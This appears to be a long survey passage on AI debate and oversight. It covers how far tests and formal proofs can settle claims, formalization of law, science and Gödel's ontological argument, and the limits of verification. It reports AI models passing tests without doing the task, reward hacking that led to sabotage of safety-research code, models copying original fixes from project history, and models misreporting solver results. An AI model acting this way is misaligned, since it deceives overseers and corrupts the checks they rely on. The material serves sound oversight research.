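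METR also checked whether the tests had rejected patches that maintainers would accept. Maintainers reviewed 31 failed patches, covering 27 tasks, and would have merged a failed patch in only one task (3.7%). The two studies measured different things, which may explain why this rate seems low next to OpenAI's audit. OpenAI's engineers assessed whether the tests could reject a working program, but METR's maintainers might turn down a working patch for other reasons. With only 27 tasks, the true rate could also be as high as about 19%.

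Human verdicts are an imperfect standard. In another study covered by Wu and colleagues, 35 professional developers assessed 189 patches, with five developers judging each patch, and all five agreed on only 118. A test at least returns the same result each time if the environment is fixed, though that result may be wrong.

### Passing the test without doing the task

Tests become less reliable when an AI system learns from them, which can happen without any intent to cheat. In an experiment by Wu and colleagues, AI systems wrote both the programs and the visible tests for 449 tasks. Among the first programs that passed these tests, 50 of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 229 and 58 of GPT-4o's 176 failed hidden tests. The models then revised their programs using the visible test results. Each ended up with 22 more programs that passed the visible tests, but the number that also passed the hidden tests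 rose by only 8 for Claude and 9 for GPT-4o.

Searching through many candidates has a similar effect. In two older repair tools, wrong patches that passed the tests outnumbered correct ones by orders of magnitude, so a tool that stopped at the first passing patch would usually stop at a wrong one. Training a debater to produce programs that pass is a far longer search.

Models have also learned to cheat deliberately. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) gave a model information about ways to cheat on tests, then trained it on real coding tasks where those methods worked. The model learned to pass the tests without doing the tasks. It also began to misbehave in situations unrelated to the tests, for example by sabotaging code for safety research. Besides causing a few wrong verdicts, weak tests in training could therefore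 make a debater dishonest about other things.

A more recent conference talk, summarized by AI Engineer (2026), reported that some models solving benchmark tasks searched the project's stored history for the original fix. Claude Opus 4.6 reportedly tried this in 25% of the attempts examined and Opus 4.7 in 18%, compared with about 1% for Gemini models and none for GPT models. The summary gives neither the number of attempts nor how often the search succeeded. OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified found another shortcut in GPT-5.2, which solved 31 tasks that the auditors considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter that the description did not ask for, and the model's reasoning shows that it remembered the parameter from the software's release notes.

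A zero-sum debate gives Bob a reason to report such tricks, and copying the original fix would at least produce a working program. The greater danger is that a program interferes with its own test. In one early repair experiment, the software under repair was the PHP interpreter, and the patched interpreter helped judge whether its own tests had passed. Honest mistakes in the surrounding code can also affect results. On SWE-bench Verified, correcting how the benchmark parses its test logs changed the results of 79 patches. The trusted base of a test therefore includes the software that runs it and records the result, and neither debater should be able to alter that software.

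### Programs with proofs, and who writes the specification

A proof covers every input, including the delivery note that only Alice knows about. It also removes the incentive to guess which inputs the judge will try. But a proof needs a specification, and proving that a program meets one used to take experts months or years.

AI systems have made the proofs much easier to produce. *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It*, by an engineer at the software verification company Galois, describes a 2025 attempt to have Claude Code formalize a 2009 paper on reasoning about multithreaded programs. Claude Code wrote 2,535 lines of Lean and got about halfway through the plan, but the engineer thought doing the work by hand would have been faster. The most damaging mistakes were conceptual ones that Lean did not detect. Claude wrote them into its comments and later relied on those comments as if they were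 true. A year later, an AI agent could produce the verified version of zlib.

People still had to read the definitions in the 2025 project, and making proofs easier to produce does not shorten that task. The engineer trusted the theorems because Lean had checked them, but estimated that definitions made up more than 60% of the code. (Based on the post's own line counts, the share appears to be about half.) Auditing all the definitions would have been hard work, and the engineer doubted that most projects could reduce the audit to a few definitions that are obviously right.

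People could also leave the specification to an AI system, but the tests that these systems write give reason for caution. Banik (2026), in *All Smoke, No Alarm*, classified 86,156 changes to test files by five coding agents on GitHub and found that 80.2% had only a weak explicit check of the result or none at all. Some of these tests may be better than they look, because a test without an explicit check can still reveal a crash and the classification is based on the form of the code. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) examined agents' attempts to make software faster. More than a third of these patches changed tests, but only one in nine included a performance test. In most of the merged patches with tests, the tests also passed on the old code, so passing them was no evidence that the patch had improved anything.

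Banik found that maintainers were somewhat more likely to merge patches with strong checks, after adjusting for patch size, the agent and other factors. But *Merged, Not Measured* found no association between whether a patch included a test and whether it was merged.

In a debate, Bob can attack a specification in the same ways he can attack any other formal statement. *Maestro* (2026), a system that coordinates AI agents to write formal proofs, accepts such an attack only if it includes a compiled proof of the exact opposite or a compiled counterexample. An AI judge must still confirm that the proof or counterexample fits the statement.

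A concrete case can also settle a dispute over what the specification should be. Suppose Alice's specification applies the £50 limit for free delivery before the voucher and Bob's applies it after. A machine can search for an order that the two treat differently, such as one for £55 with a £10 voucher. The judge then only has to ask the shop whether that customer should pay for delivery. This is much easier than reading two specifications, but it works only if the shop has an answer. The researchers who inspected SWE-bench patches by hand often had no such answer.

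## Attempts to machine-check arguments in law, science and philosophy

Like many rules in tax and benefit law, the shop's rule on free delivery has a threshold and an amount to calculate. Once somebody has decided how vouchers count, a program can apply the rule to any order. Rules like this are a natural place to start formalizing arguments outside mathematics and software. Other kinds of argument leave more implicit, and attempts to formalize them cover only scattered parts of each field.

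### Statutes and policies as code

Catala (Merigoux, Chataing and Protzenko, 2021) is a programming language for statutes. Each paragraph of the law gets its own piece of code, so a lawyer can compare the two. Statutes often state a general rule in one place and its exceptions in another, and Catala keeps this structure. Suppose a shop's terms say that delivery costs £4, that it is free on orders over £50 and, on another page, that furniture always costs £20 to deliver. A programmer would normally merge these into one condition, but in Catala each rule stays where it is and applies unless an exception with a higher priority does. Its designers used it for complex sections of the US tax code and for French family benefits.

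Catala is meant for the parts of the law that amount to a calculation. Other parts use terms such as "reasonable", which lawyers call open-textured. A rule that excuses a reasonable delay can be written in code, but somebody must tell the program whether the delay was reasonable. A programmer could instead define "reasonable" as up to 14 days, but this changes the rule unless a court or legislature has adopted that limit. The problem is old. *Reasoners or Translators?* (2026), a study of AI and tax law, cites earlier work on open-textured law and a version of the British Nationality Act written as a logic program.

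Even precise rules depend on unstated context. Most traffic laws, for example, depend on facts about lanes, signs and oncoming traffic that aren't in the text. *Structured Four-Stage Legal Translation* (2026) therefore has a language model describe the scene in ordinary words before translating a rule into Prolog, a logic programming language. A person can read the description and see what the model has assumed.

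Companies have started to translate their own policies in a similar way. According to *VERAFI* (2025), Amazon's Automated Reasoning checks use a language model to turn a policy document into rules for a solver, a program that checks whether a set of formulas can all be true at once. Each rule has a formal version and one in ordinary language, which helps a reviewer, but the model writes both and they may not match.

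Some mistakes in translating instructions into formal rules are easy for a machine to find. *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (2026) translates instructions for AI agents into Cedar, a language for rules about who may do what. A fixed program rejects rules that contradict one another or have no effect, but a language model judges whether the rules match the instructions.

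People also find it hard to tell what a formal policy allows. Vatsa, Hall and Eiers built a tool that works out which requests a policy permits and describes them in readable form (*Neurosymbolic Characterization for Reliable Access Control Policy Analysis*, 2025). When people reviewed changes to policies in a test, the tool raised their accuracy on the hardest part from 39% to 93%. The reviewers still had to know which requests the policy was supposed to permit.

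### Contracts that leave things unsaid

In *Know Your Limits*, Wang, Wong-Toropainen and colleagues (2026) measured how often ordinary legal reading goes beyond strict logic. They used a dataset built from 607 real confidentiality agreements. Each example pairs a clause with a statement and is labelled by whether the statement follows from the clause, contradicts it or does neither. They relabelled 400 examples under a strict rule, by which a statement follows only if it must be true whenever the clause is. This changed 109 labels, 89 of them from "follows" or "contradicts" to "neither".

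In one example, a clause covers all information, however the parties disclose or record it. Most readers would take this to include spoken information, but in strict logic that follows only with the added premise that speaking is a way of disclosing information. Even with written guidelines, the two annotators agreed on only 81% of the examples, and they mostly disagreed about whether a statement followed or needed an extra assumption.

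Five language models then translated the examples into logic, and a solver produced the verdicts. With translations by Claude Sonnet 4.6, 74.5% of the verdicts were right. The other models scored between 42.1% and 60.3%, while always answering "neither" would have scored 48%. Some translations contained invented rules. One model added permissions and obligations that were not in the original clause, which was about returning materials on request. Newer models will probably make fewer such mistakes, as they do in mathematics, but better translation cannot show which unstated assumptions the parties shared.

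When Wang and colleagues asked the models to run the solver on their own translations, the models also often reported an answer that the solver did not give. This happened in 15.3% of cases for OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B and 52.5% for Qwen2.5-72B. A judge in a debate should therefore run the solver instead of relying on a debater's report.

When the solver answers "neither", Wang and colleagues suggest having it find the smallest set of extra assumptions that would settle the question. A lawyer would then decide only whether to accept those assumptions. In the example above, the assumption would be that speaking counts as disclosure. This would make a good leaf claim, because the lawyer could judge it without reading the rest of the argument.

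### Checking a model's reasoning step by step

Unstated assumptions are also the main obstacle to checking the reasoning that language models write out before they answer. *VeriCoT* (Feng, Weir and colleagues, 2025) translates this reasoning into logic one step at a time. In the paper's example, the question is whether Charlie, born in 2005, qualifies for a benefit in 2023. One step is that Charlie is at most 18. A solver finds that this does not follow from anything established so far, because nothing connects age with year of birth. A language model then searches the source document and common sense for the missing premise. It adds that a person's age is at most the current year minus the year of birth, and the step now follows. If the model finds no suitable premise, VeriCoT marks the step as ungrounded.

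Feng and colleagues write that VeriCoT would have reported a contradiction if the step had said "at most 15", but the premise only sets an upper limit of 18, which is compatible with being at most 15. The step would be ungrounded. To refute it, an opponent in a debate would have to supply a further premise, such as that somebody born in 2005 is at least 17 in 2023.

They tested the method on questions about US tax law and on biomedical questions that came with research abstracts:

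| | Tax law (367 questions) | Biomedicine (340 questions) |
|---|---|---|
| Answers with every step verified | 15.2% | 25.3% |
| The same, after the model revised reasoning that had failed | 25.2% | 33.4% |
| Correct answers among those first verified | 87.0% | 84.3% |
| Correct answers overall | 80.0% | 81.4% |
| Premises from the source that an AI judge confirmed | 93.5% | 87.3% |
| Common-sense premises that the judge accepted | 83.9% | 93.0% |

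These two tests only weakly support Feng and colleagues' claim that verification strongly predicts a correct answer. The method at first verified only about 56 tax answers and 86 biomedical ones, so differences of seven and three percentage points could be due to chance. About one in eight of the verified tax answers was marked wrong even though every step had passed, so a premise, a translation or the answer key must have been at fault.

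Most failures were ungrounded steps, but the solver also found contradictions. In one biomedical case, the model wrote that certain channels in cell membranes let through molecules of up to 1,000 daltons (a unit of molecular mass) and that they could deliver large therapeutic molecules. These claims conflict only if all such therapeutic molecules are heavier than 1,000 daltons. A language model had supplied that premise as common sense, but it is a claim about chemistry that an expert might dispute.

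In a tax case, VeriCoT could not translate a remark that there "might be jurisdictional implications", because its logic could not express possibility. The model then dropped the remark, which the answer did not depend on, and its reasoning passed the check. But a debater who wins by making checkable claims has a reason to leave out doubts that do affect the answer.

*LogicTrack* (Hu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) checks each step as the model writes it and makes the model try again when a step fails. On the same collection of tax problems, between 33% and 55% of the steps written by seven models went unverified without the method. With it, the share fell to between 10% and 24% for six of the models but rose from 55% to 68% for Gemini 2.5. More verified steps did not always mean better answers. Mistral-7B's unverified share fell by more than half, but its accuracy fell slightly, from 59.9% to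 58.8%. Hu and colleagues did not test biomedical questions. Their verification rates look much higher than VeriCoT's partly because they count individual steps, while VeriCoT's count only answers in which every step passed.

The results are better when the premises are already in formal language. Ansari and Liza (2026), in *Verifying Human-Written Reasoning References*, studied people's written solutions to general logic problems whose premises came with formal versions. A language model translated 90.6% of 1,514 steps into formal language. Ansari and Liza checked 1,305 steps and found that 82.4% followed from the premises the writer had cited. Of the 230 that failed, 191 followed from the problem's full set of premises, so the writer had only left out a premise. The other 39 comprised 21 reasoning errors, 11 translation errors and 7 errors in the dataset. Ansari and Liza also examined 50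 steps that had passed and found that 46 of the translations were faithful.

In *Prove What You Can*, Canoğlu and Qara (2026) do not count a failed check against a step, because checks often fail for reasons other than an error in the step. They keep the steps that a theorem prover can verify and use them only when the model's own answer is uncertain. On four sets of logic problems, this corrected 326 answers and made 19 correct answers wrong.

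Whoever writes down the premises may also adjust them to fit the argument. *VeryTrace* (Zhong, Tanriverdi and colleagues, 2026) has one language model extract the facts and conditions from a problem without seeing the proposed solution, so it cannot leave out a condition because the solution breaks it. A second model translates the solution. A program then checks the calculations, and a language model judges whatever remains in ordinary language. A debate could use the same safeguard by fixing the premises before either side argues.

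### Derivations and models in science

Scientific arguments often derive a conclusion from a model, which is a set of assumptions about how something works. A proof assistant can check the derivation, but the model may still not fit the world.

Two Lean libraries for such derivations appeared in June 2026, according to the Lean FRO, the organization that develops Lean. StatLib covers mathematical statistics, and EconLib, from the company Axiom, covers economic theory. A well-known theorem in economics is that a competitive market leaves no way to make one person better off without making somebody else worse off. A kernel could confirm that this follows from the textbook assumptions, for instance that no buyer or seller can influence prices and that there are no side effects such as pollution. Most disputes about economic policy are about the separate question of whether actual markets meet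 those assumptions.

A small example comes from system identification, the branch of engineering that builds mathematical models of machines from measurements. In *From Pen-and-Paper to Machine-Checked Proofs*, Mejari, Piga and Forgione (2026) consider a device whose output is its input multiplied by an unknown constant. Dividing the output by a nonzero input gives the constant, and Lean confirms that this estimate is exact. If the constant is 3 and the input is 2, but the sensor reads 6.2 instead of 6, the estimate is 3.1. The theorem is still valid, but it doesn't apply to this measurement because its model leaves out sensor error.

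Formalization can also expose gaps in accepted derivations. Mejari and colleagues formalized a lemma from a standard 1999 textbook about recovering a noise signal from the disturbance it causes. The textbook's proof changes the order of an infinite double sum, which Lean rejects without a justification. This step can fail. For example, if the disturbance at each moment is the current noise minus half the previous noise, and each noise value is half the one before, then the disturbance is always zero and the lemma's formula recovers zero instead of the noise.

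Mejari and colleagues supplied this counterexample and proved a corrected lemma that holds with probability one instead of for every possible sequence. Random noise would almost never follow the counterexample's pattern, so the gap probably did no practical harm. They know of no earlier machine-checked work in system identification, but control engineering has a few examples, including a proof about a controller that swings a pendulum upright.

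A program can also help decide whether a model fits by comparing the model's predictions with data. But the debaters must first agree which data to use and how much error to allow, and their dispute may be about those choices.

### Gödel's ontological argument

In philosophy, the premises are often the most disputed part of an argument. In 1970 the logician Kurt Gödel sketched a proof that a God-like being, meaning one with every "positive" property, necessarily exists. The proof uses modal logic, which deals with possibility and necessity. Researchers have worked on checking it by machine since at least 2013, when *Formalization, Mechanization and Automation of Gödel's Proof of God's Existence* appeared.

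Gödel's original axioms contradict one another because of how he defined an essence. He defined an essence of a thing as a property that implies all the thing's properties, but he didn't require the thing to have that property itself. An impossible property, such as being a round square, implies every other property, so it counts as an essence of everything. Under Gödel's definition of necessary existence, a thing exists necessarily only if each of its essences must belong to something. Nothing can meet this condition, because there cannot be a round square. Yet one axiom makes necessary existence a positive property, and the other axioms imply that any positive property could belong to something.

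*Gödel's and Scott's Variants of the Ontological Argument in Lean 4* (2026) repeats earlier work done in the proof assistant Isabelle and derives this contradiction under three readings of "every" and "some". *Computer Science and Metaphysics* (2019) identifies the axioms in Gödel's manuscript that cause it.

Adding the condition that a thing must have its own essence repairs Gödel's argument. The logician Dana Scott's version includes this condition, as does one of Gödel's earlier versions. Proofs in both Isabelle and Lean confirm that the repaired axioms imply the necessary existence of a God-like being, given a standard assumption about possibility. *Proofs Without Nominals* (Benzmüller, 2026) also describes a model of one repaired set of axioms, which shows that this set is consistent.

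The axioms also imply that everything true is necessarily true, a result known as modal collapse. For example, if it is raining today, it could not have been dry. Anyone who finds this absurd has a reason to reject at least one axiom, though the proof doesn't show which.

A lot also depends on how one reads the axiom that combining "any number" of positive properties gives another positive property. If "any number" includes zero, it follows almost at once that a God-like being exists, because the axiom would otherwise make the absence of such a being a positive property. Benzmüller considers this too easy to be convincing and requires at least two different properties. With this requirement, the axioms of one repaired version imply that a God-like being is impossible, unless one also changes a definition. Proof assistants can work out what follows from each reading, but not which one Gödel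 meant.

Even the logic is hard to translate faithfully. The formal versions represent modal logic inside a richer logic that can refer to particular possible worlds, which the language of Gödel's argument cannot do. In July 2026 Benzmüller suggested in a talk that AI systems might help settle some open questions about the argument. Proofs for most of these questions followed within a day, but they remained private because they seemed to depend on naming worlds. An audit of 427 results from the earlier Isabelle work then certified 313 of the existing proofs as free of this problem. Benzmüller supplied new proofs for the other 114.

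None of this work addresses whether necessary existence is a positive property, or whether "positive" has a clear meaning. In a debate about Gödel's argument, a machine could settle whether the conclusion follows from the axioms, and the debaters would then have to argue about an axiom. The same is true of the few other philosophical arguments that researchers have formalized, such as Alan Gewirth's attempt to derive a basic principle of ethics from what it means to act.

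### Comparison by field

| Field | What a machine can settle | What people must supply as a premise | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tax and benefit statutes | The amount due under the coded rules | The facts of the case, and the meaning of open terms such as "reasonable" | Moderate. Catala handles complex sections of real law, but only parts that amount to a calculation |
| Company policies | Whether the rules allow a request, and whether they conflict | What the policy is supposed to allow | Moderate for the formal checks, weak for the translation |
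| Contracts | Whether a statement follows from a clause and a list of assumptions | The assumptions that the parties left unstated | Weak. Wang and colleagues studied one kind of contract, and readers often disagreed |
| AI reasoning about tax law | Whether a translated step follows from its premises | The statute, the facts and background knowledge | Weak. Feng and colleagues at first verified all the steps for 15.2% of answers |
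| AI reasoning about biomedicine | Whether a translated step follows from its premises | Research findings and background knowledge | Weak. The figure was 25.3%, from a single study |
| Statistics, economics and engineering | Whether a result follows from a model | That the model fits the world | Strong for individual theorems, but the libraries are new and cover little so far |
| Philosophy | Whether axioms are consistent and the conclusion follows | That the axioms are true, and what their terms mean | Strong for Gödel's argument, which two proof assistants have checked, but few other arguments have had this treatment |

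## Arguments about what no machine check can settle

In each of these fields, people have to supply the premises before a machine can check what follows from them. Computer scientists and philosophers argued about this division of labor long before AI debate, when they asked whether anyone could prove a program correct.

### Belief as a social process

In *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* (1979), De Millo, Lipton and Perlis argue that a written proof does little by itself to make mathematicians believe a theorem. They come to believe it after colleagues have read the proof, put it in their own words, generalized it and used the result elsewhere. Even then they can be wrong. Mathematicians accepted Kempe's 1879 proof of the four-colour conjecture for eleven years before Heawood found a fatal flaw.

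One of their examples looks a lot like a debate. Two groups of topologists, one American and one Japanese, announced contradictory results about the same object. They exchanged proofs, and neither group could find a mistake in the other's, though each had every reason to look for one. A third group then reached the American result, and the Japanese group went back to reconsider. If the first two groups had formalized their results with the same definitions, a sound kernel could have accepted at most one of the proofs.

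De Millo and colleagues thought that proofs about programs could never earn belief in this way, because they are so long and dull that nobody would read them. They imagined a programmer who submits 300 lines of code and gets back 20,000 lines of proof and the word "VERIFIED". Trusting that word would be blind faith. In practice, they expected every large program to come back "NOT VERIFIED".

They also object that a program starts from an informal wish, so the step from that wish to a formal specification must be informal. Real specifications are also long and peculiar. The French national railway's payroll, for example, had more than 3,000 pay rates. Because changing one line can wreck a program, they see no reason to expect a proof to survive even a small revision.

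The journal printed replies in *Comments on Social Processes and Proofs* (1979). Leslie Lamport argued that a theorem either follows from the axioms or doesn't, and that voting can't decide which. W. D. Maurer compared a program verifier to a compiler, whose output nobody reads either. He also responded to the point about revisions, arguing that if a programmer changes one part of a program, the proofs about the other parts still hold.

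But Maurer conceded that proof can establish only one of two kinds of correctness. It can show that a program meets its specification, but not that the specification describes what the users want. Maurer's example is a verified program that sends somebody a cheque for $0.00 because its specification didn't forbid it. Another correspondent, Joshua Turner, added that a machine-readable specification is a second program, about as long as the first and just as prone to mistakes.

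### What proof assistants have answered

In November 2026, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof of the Riemann hypothesis a day after its release, though no person had read it in full. This counts against the prediction that nobody would believe an unread proof. There was still a social process, but it concerned the formal statement and the checkers instead of the proof.

The amount of work that proofs required was a better objection at the time. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, reports that as of 2009, seL4, the core of an operating system, had 8,700 lines of code, and proving them correct had taken 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof. That is 23 lines of proof and half a day's work for each line of code. The example also shows that a verifier could return "VERIFIED" for a real system if people were willing to do that much work.

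AI has since reduced the time needed to formalize proofs. Cook estimates in *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about* that formalizing OpenAI's 166-page paper by hand would have taken 132,800 person-hours, while OpenAI needed 17 hours to verify its proof in Lean. The estimate is rough because it assumes that a page of research takes 20 times as much effort as a page of an undergraduate textbook. Bastounis and colleagues also showed that the Lean proof does not follow the written one, so the 17-hour verification did not check those 166 pages.

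Proof assistants also now handle much of the tedious detail. De Millo and colleagues pointed out that a phrase such as "without loss of generality" can stand for an enormous amount of formal work. A Mathlib command named after that phrase does part of this work.

None of this addresses the informal step from what someone wants to the specification. De Millo and Lipton still defended their paper at an online event in 2021, where the moderator agreed with them. Computational Complexity's *I went to the "debate" about Program Verif and the Lipton-Demillo-Perlis paper* (2021) judged that the paper's points had survived. But Lipton (2019), in *A Polemical Overreach*, reports that a colleague of the editor of a collection of classic papers wanted it left out for polemical overreach. Lamport, in a later note on his own *Letter to the Editor*, credits the paper with excellent observations but objects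 that it offered a choice between ignoring verification and believing its most naive advocates.

"Overreach" fairly describes the claim that verification was bound to fail, but not the point about the informal step. Maurer accepted that point in 1979, and the measurements of faithfulness have since confirmed it.

### Abstract programs and physical machines

The philosopher James Fetzer thought De Millo and colleagues had reached the right conclusion for the wrong reason. In *Program verification* (1988), he distinguishes algorithms, which are logical structures, from programs, which make physical machines do things. People can prove facts about algorithms, but they can know about programs only from experience, as they know about bridges and weather. He concludes that no proof could ever guarantee how a program will perform.

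Ladkin (2019), in *Fetzer*, refutes the claim that program verification is impossible. To verify a program is to compare it with a specification, and a one-line proof shows that a program meets any specification that everything satisfies. This is correct, but it shows only that verification is possible. A guarantee that rules nothing out is useless, just as the shop had no use for a definition of "sorted" that fits every list.

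The logician Jon Barwise gave a more useful reply in *Mathematical Proofs of Computer System Correctness* (1989), which treats verification as applied mathematics. The theorem is about a mathematical model of the computer, and it is informative about the real computer to the extent that the model fits. Engineers rely on such models all the time. The mistake, which Barwise calls the Fallacy of Identification, is to forget that the model and the computer are different things.

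Barwise considers the gap fairly small for computers, because people built them and know how they work, but much larger for the people who use them. Barwise calls modelling the solar system "a piece of cake" compared with modelling a user, since a good model of a user might have to include what she believes about the program, what she wants and whether she can use a mouse quickly.

Smith's *The Limits of Correctness* (1985) considers a system that should launch a missile only if an attack is real. A proof may establish that the computer will raise the voltage on a certain line by 3 volts under certain conditions, but not that there is an attack. An American operator once mistakenly loaded a training tape of a simulated Soviet attack onto a computer that, by chance, then went into service. A proof that the program processes its input correctly would not have protected against this, because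 the input was false.

Paulson (2025) says in *The philosophical problem of induction, and the problem of Fetzer* that Fetzer's argument works only against someone who claims that proofs make testing unnecessary. Gerwin Klein, who worked on seL4, told Paulson that its developers still test the code that the proof assumes is correct and the versions of the system that the proof doesn't cover. They also test how fast the system runs, whether it works with other software, and whether its interface is what they intended.

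Fetzer's doubt applies to a leaf claim about a running program, but it is usually small. A debater who suspects the hardware can ask for a second run on a different machine. Doubts about the input or the user are harder to resolve, because another run will start from the same input.

### Doubt about logic and doubt about premises

Engineers who write safety cases use a practical version of this distinction. In *Logic and Epistemology in Safety Cases*, Rushby (2013) separates the question of how complete and accurate our knowledge of the system and its surroundings is from the question of whether we reason correctly from that knowledge. The first takes human experience and insight, while a machine can in principle check the second. The slides *Logic and Epistemology* (2013) call doubts about the two "epistemic doubt" and "logic doubt". Rushby regards reducing epistemic doubt as the main challenge.

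Suppose the shop wants to deliver parcels by robot, and Alice claims the robot will stop before it hits anyone standing in its path. It travels at 2 metres per second, its brakes take 2 metres per second off its speed every second, and its sensor detects a person 1.5 metres ahead. If it brakes at once, its stopping distance is its speed squared divided by twice the braking rate, or 4/4 = 1 metre. A machine can check that this is less than 1.5 metres.

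Bob replies that the brakes are half as strong on wet leaves, so the robot would take 2 metres to stop and would hit the person. A machine can check this calculation too, and both calculations are correct. The checks don't settle whether the brakes are that weak on wet leaves, or whether the robot will meet any.

Rushby's slides suggest keeping such premises inside a formal argument by using "because I say so" rules, which let an expert's judgment stand as a step. Software can then show reviewers what happens if they change that judgment. In the robot example, Alice's conclusion holds as long as the brakes slow the robot by at least 1.33 metres per second every second, so the judge only needs to know whether the brakes could ever be weaker than that. A debate could use this method to make its leaf claims less demanding and to keep premises that the conclusion doesn't need from reaching the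 judge.

Some epistemic doubt always remains. In a talk on assurance cases, which include safety cases, Rushby (2017) lists random faults, incomplete knowledge and flawed tools as reasons not to expect such a case to prove its claim. Rushby (2020), in *The Indefeasibility Criterion for Assurance Cases*, asks instead for a belief so well justified that people have dealt with every doubt and objection. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases*, judge such confidence by logical soundness, probability, dialectical examination (the search for objections) and the remaining risk. A proof checker's kernel helps with logical soundness, but in a debate the search for objections is Bob's job.

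### The dispute over guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple et al., 2024) proposes applying formal proof to the behaviour of AI systems themselves, using three components. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings. A safety specification describes which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces a proof, which others can check, that the system meets the specification according to the world model. The guarantee can be a limit on the probability of harm instead of a certainty.

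For the delivery robot, the world model would cover its speed, brakes and sensor, and the specification might be that it never touches a person. The proof would hold for every situation the model describes, including ones no tester would have tried.

The model may leave out the wet leaves, and the specification has problems too. A robot that never leaves the shop satisfies it, and one parked across a wheelchair ramp may as well, but a parked robot violates it if somebody walks into it. Barwise and Smith raised the same kinds of problems, and a general-purpose AI system would need a model of far more than a pavement. In a talk titled *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds argues that none of three common reasons for promoting formal verification is sufficient, and that many papers substantially overclaim. Hatfield-Dodds likes the technique and wants it used as one method among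 several.

Proponents can answer the first objection by making the model pessimistic. If the proof assumes only that the brakes slow the robot by at least half a metre per second every second, it holds on wet leaves and a good deal of ice. But the robot must travel at no more than about 1.2 metres per second. More pessimistic assumptions lower that limit, eventually to the point where the robot can't move at all. Someone must still judge whether the assumed braking rate is pessimistic enough.

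Another answer is that proofs have become easier to produce. Omohundro, one of the proposal's co-authors, wrote in September 2024 that he had been waiting for language models that could prove theorems, write verified software and translate claims into formal language. He thought OpenAI's o1 model, released that week, might be the turning point, and he wanted to use these abilities to harden today's infrastructure against AI-assisted attacks. Models have since made a lot of progress in all three areas, so the verifier now looks like the most realistic part of the proposal. In Rushby's terms, though, this progress reduces only the doubt about logic.

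The proposal is therefore most convincing where people have designed most of what must be modeled. It is more convincing for a rule about which messages a server may accept, because the network protocol has a written definition, than for a rule that an AI system must not harm anyone, which requires a model of people.

### Sorting the steps of a meta-analysis

Research mixes the two kinds of doubt more finely. Brown-Cohen and colleagues illustrate their protocol for varying human answers with a meta-analysis, a study that combines the results of earlier studies. The question is whether caffeine improves learning in college students. The researcher's plan, which serves as the procedure *M*, has four steps, the second of which has two parts. Most of them contain a machine check, a lookup of what a study reports and a human judgment:

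| Step of the plan | Machine check | Lookup | Human judgment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Search for studies | Whether the same search gives the same list | Which studies the database contains | Whether the search terms were adequate |
| 2a. Drop studies with clear methodological flaws | Usually none | What the study reports about its methods | Whether a flaw is serious |
| 2b. Keep randomized trials that measure final exam performance after at least six weeks | Whether the reported length is at least six weeks | The design, length and outcome that the study reports | Borderline cases, such as a trial that many students left in week five |
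| 3. Combine the results with a random effects model, which allows the true effect to differ between studies | The calculation | Each study's result and margin of error | Which version of the model to use |
| 4. Look for features of the studies that explain why their results differ | The calculation | The features of each study | Which features to include |

Lookups need little human judgment. If Alice quotes a sentence from a study, a program can confirm that the sentence is there. But the sentence may be false. A paper can report that students were assigned to groups at random when an assistant actually let them choose, and searching the text won't reveal that.

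A machine can do less in step 2a than in any other step, yet this step can decide the result. Suppose four studies each have a standard error (a measure of uncertainty) of 1 point. Three found that caffeine raised exam scores, by 3, 2 and 2 points, and the fourth found that it lowered them by 3. With a common version of the random effects model, the average effect across all four is a gain of 1 point, with a 95% confidence interval from −1.7 to 3.7, so caffeine may do nothing. Without the fourth study, the average is 2.3 points and the interval runs from 1.2 to 3.5, so caffeine seems to help. A machine can verify both calculations, but which one to use depends on whether the fourth study has a serious flaw.

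In Brown-Cohen and colleagues' example, Alice excludes a study and states a probability of 3/4 that a person would call it clearly flawed. If Bob objects, human raters answer the question, and Alice wins if the share who call the study clearly flawed is close enough to 3/4. The raters therefore settle how many people see a clear flaw, which may not be the same as whether there is one. If most raters share a mistaken idea about which flaws matter, Alice has to predict their mistaken answers to win.

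The method also needs a fairly clear majority. When the answer depends on the fourth study, the procedure answers that caffeine helps exactly as often as it drops that study. That probability is 3/4, which is above the 2/3 the theorem requires for a yes. If only 60% of people saw a serious flaw, the probability would fall between 1/3 and 2/3, where the theorem guarantees nothing.

People must judge more of the debate if Alice also writes the plan. In a second version of the example, the researcher asks only whether caffeine improves learning, and Alice must propose a method, justify it and carry it out. People may then have to judge her reasons for requiring six weeks rather than twelve, or whether final exams measure learning. In the first version, the researcher settled these questions before the debate began.

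### Whether people are left with the hard leaves

Machine checks remove the leaf claims that have agreed rules, so the remaining claims may be harder on average. Suppose a machine can settle 900 of 1,000 possible leaf claims, and people would misjudge 1% of those 900 and 10% of the other 100. Without the machine, people get 19 of the 1,000 wrong, or 1.9%. With it, they get 10 of the remaining 100 wrong, or 10%. A developer who had measured the judges on the full mixture would expect an error rate of 1.9%, about a fifth of the actual rate. A dishonest debater who can steer the debate needs only one of those 10 mistakes to win.

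The 2025 safety case by Buhl and colleagues assumes good human input only on the questions that people judge. Adding machine checks changes which questions those are, so a developer would have to measure the judges' accuracy again on the questions left to them.

Buhl and colleagues make the assumption easier to meet by limiting the AI system to conceptual and empirical questions about AI research, where they expect people to have less systematic bias, and excluding questions that involve value judgments. The two kinds of question are not always clearly separate, as in their sample task of choosing a rule for caching context, which means storing text that a model will need again. A program can measure how much time and memory each rule takes, but somebody must decide how much memory a faster system is worth. If the developer decides this when setting the task, the debaters only have to argue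 about measurements.

For other questions, the protocol itself would have to tolerate human error. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest two versions of this problem. In one, people are wrong about a limited but arbitrary set of questions, and in the other, the questions they get wrong are random. The first is closer to systematic error, because a shared bias does not produce random mistakes. In a 2025 post, *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, Irving returned to systematic errors and looked for procedures that still give the right answer when people's mistakes are fairly rare but nobody knows where they are. The assumption that mistakes are rare fails for any debate that depends on a type of question nearly everyone misjudges, such as which flaws in a study are serious.

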